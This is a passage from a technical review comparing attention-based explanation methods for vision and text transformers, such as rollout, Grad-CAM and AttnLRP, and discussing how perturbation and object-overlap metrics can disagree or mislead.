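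Their own ablation supports this. In simpler text classifiers on Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 0.31 for raw attention and 0.02 for attention times gradient. Multiplying attention by the absolute value of the gradient, which removes the sign, gave a rate of 0.15. About half of the improvement therefore came from choosing more influential tokens, without information about the direction of their influence.

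The test ignores the size of the effect, so a rise in confidence of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.5. If most tokens hardly matter, many of the outcomes are due to chance. A violation is most informative when reported with the change in probability.

### Why the results conflict

Comparing rollout with last-layer attention in the same model isolates the effect of combining layers. Combining them helped on both inspection datasets and, in the earlier perturbation results, on a standard ImageNet ViT-Base. It made no difference in the breast MRI model, and it made the ranking worse in Bousselham and colleagues' four OpenCLIP models, by far the most in the largest one.

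Depth is a likely cause, since the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike with every layer. But it can't be the only cause, because the smallest OpenCLIP model has 12 layers, as does the ViT-Tiny that worked well on wafers. Attention sinks, which depend on both a model's training and its size, could explain some of the rest.

Fine-tuning may also affect the results. The wafer model learned its attention weights for that task alone, while the MVTec model started from weights trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning can change how the classifier uses the CLS vector without changing most of the attention pattern. The paper suggests that the MVTec model's attention only partly matches its final decisions. The two experiments also differ in their images, their classes and the effect of blanking a pixel, and the MVTec results come from a single training run. Training one model from scratch and fine-tuning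 another on the same dataset would be a fairer test of the effect of fine-tuning.

Changing only the measure sometimes reverses the ranking of two methods. In Liu and colleagues' transformers, rollout had slightly fewer polarity violations than raw attention. But removing the top-ranked 5% to 50% of tokens lowered the probability by an average of 0.136 for raw attention and only 0.073 for rollout, where a larger drop is better. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares methods on a vision-language model that answers questions about images. On correctly answered questions, AttnLRP did better than rollout on insertion (0.560 to 0.541) and on deletion, where lower is better (0.380 to 0.429). Rollout did better (0.403 to 0.389) on a version of insertion that also takes the size of the attribution scores into account.

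### Overlap with the object is a separate measurement

Many papers report both a perturbation score and a measure of how well the map matches the object, and the two can favour different methods. Object-matching scores can also be high by chance. The pointing game, for example, counts a hit if the map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. In Nishankar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures, that box covers 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61, compared with 0.64 for rollout on ViT-B/16.

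Any compact blob near the centre of the picture does well on this test. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on a Swin model, but only 51% of its relevance fell inside the object's exact outline. A centred blob would probably do well in perturbation tests too, because covering the middle of a photograph usually covers the object. Adding such a blob as a baseline alongside random order would show how much of a map's score comes from objects usually being near the centre.

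Su and Luo's ablation on VOC shows the two kinds of measurement pulling apart within one method. Overlap is the shared area of the map and the outline divided by their combined area:

| Version of BiCAM | Overlap | Perturbation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, attention scores divided by 2 (published version) | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 layers, scores divided by 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| 8 layers, scores divided by 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

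The published settings give the best overlap, but both alternatives are more faithful by the paper's perturbation test. Tuning a method on outlines may therefore make it slightly less faithful without anyone noticing.

Rollout on MVTec is a similar case. It had the worst deletion area of the four combinations but the highest overlap with the marked defects, 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. The ViT's attention may have covered the defects without ranking the pixels by how much they mattered to the model's decision.

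In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025), however, rollout had a better perturbation gap than Grad-CAM. The network in this study outlines foot ulcers in photographs and has a six-layer transformer between convolutional parts. Over 200 images, the gap was −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM, a small but statistically significant difference. Rollout did better even though it placed only 10% of its relevance inside the wound, compared with 87% for Grad-CAM.

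Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout is more faithful, but both gaps are negative. If the curves run from no pixels to all of them, a random order would give an average gap of zero, and both maps would be worse than random. If the curves cover only the top-ranked pixels, a negative gap is normal, because most of the image is still visible during deletion and most of it is missing during insertion. Asare and colleagues don't report a result for random order, which would have shown whether the maps are worse than random.
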